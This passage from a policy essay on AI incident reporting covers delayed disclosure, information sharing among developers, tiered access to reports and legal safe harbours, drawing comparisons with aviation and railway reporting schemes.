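Another option is to publish the full report later. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, so that the maker has time to issue a fix first. For AI, a fixed delay might sometimes be too short, because a developer can't always remove a model's tendency to misbehave the way it would patch ordinary software. Still, developers replace their models so often that a report published after a year would usually describe one that few people use. A state that wanted to release the redacted passages of published documents later would have to act within five years, since developers may delete the full text after that.

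Developers can also tell one another about problems. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. This is the quickest way to reach the engineers who can fix a problem, and nobody has to identify a company in public. But the agreement doesn't include regulators, smaller developers or businesses such as the insurer. How well it works is also hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of its use were unclear, and although the Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements", its 2026 brief doesn't describe any.

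Tiered access combines these approaches by giving each group a different version of the same record. For the invented hospital incident, the tiers might look like this.

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Full report and logs | At once |
| Other developers | The faulty connection and how to check for it, without the company's name | Within days |
| Accredited researchers | Report and log excerpts without patient data, under a confidentiality agreement | After the investigation |
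| Public | The cause, without the company's name | In the next annual report |
| Public | Full report, except for patient data and anything still dangerous | After a year or two |

Accredited researchers matter because they could check the agency's summary against the reports behind it. If the office described all three invented incidents as "human error", these researchers could object from outside government. Somebody has to decide who qualifies. California's recently passed law AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, could be a starting point.

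Independent researchers may be hard to find in such a small field. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out in November, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, but a researcher who reads a company's confidential reports may be working for its competitor six months later. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. An access agreement could also bar researchers from using what they learn from the reports in later jobs.

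### Whether legal protection brings in more reports

GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours, which are legal promises that a company or person who reports a problem won't face certain penalties for it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests an incentive: developers would pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

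There is encouraging evidence that such protection works for individuals, but little evidence that it works for companies. Studies in other industries have found that fear of being identified is a main reason people don't report, and some people remain afraid even when a system is anonymous. The two million aviation reports fit this, but they don't show how many people would have reported without protection. The aviation system also had a trusted operator and involved the industry early in its design.

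The US railways tried to copy it with a confidential system that NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. So confidentiality and a neutral operator weren't enough to get most companies to join. AI developers may be more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete fiercely and have few of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

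A pilot scheme therefore makes more sense than a permanent promise. Governments could judge it by the share of known incidents that companies reported before an outsider discovered them. This would be a better measure than the number of reports, which could rise because companies are more candid or because more incidents occur. Governments could also make reporting less burdensome, as Matias and Zhang recommend for New York, where they think the RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting.

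The effect of a safe harbour depends on which penalties it removes. SB 53's fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek them. A promise of leniency from that office could encourage a company to file late rather than not at all, but only legislation could protect the company from a private lawsuit like the one that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

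Any such law should protect the report but leave the underlying logs open to investigators and courts. Otherwise, companies could attach their most damaging records to a report to keep them out of a trial. The law should also withdraw the protection if a company knowingly leaves out something important, as Cruise did in its crash report.
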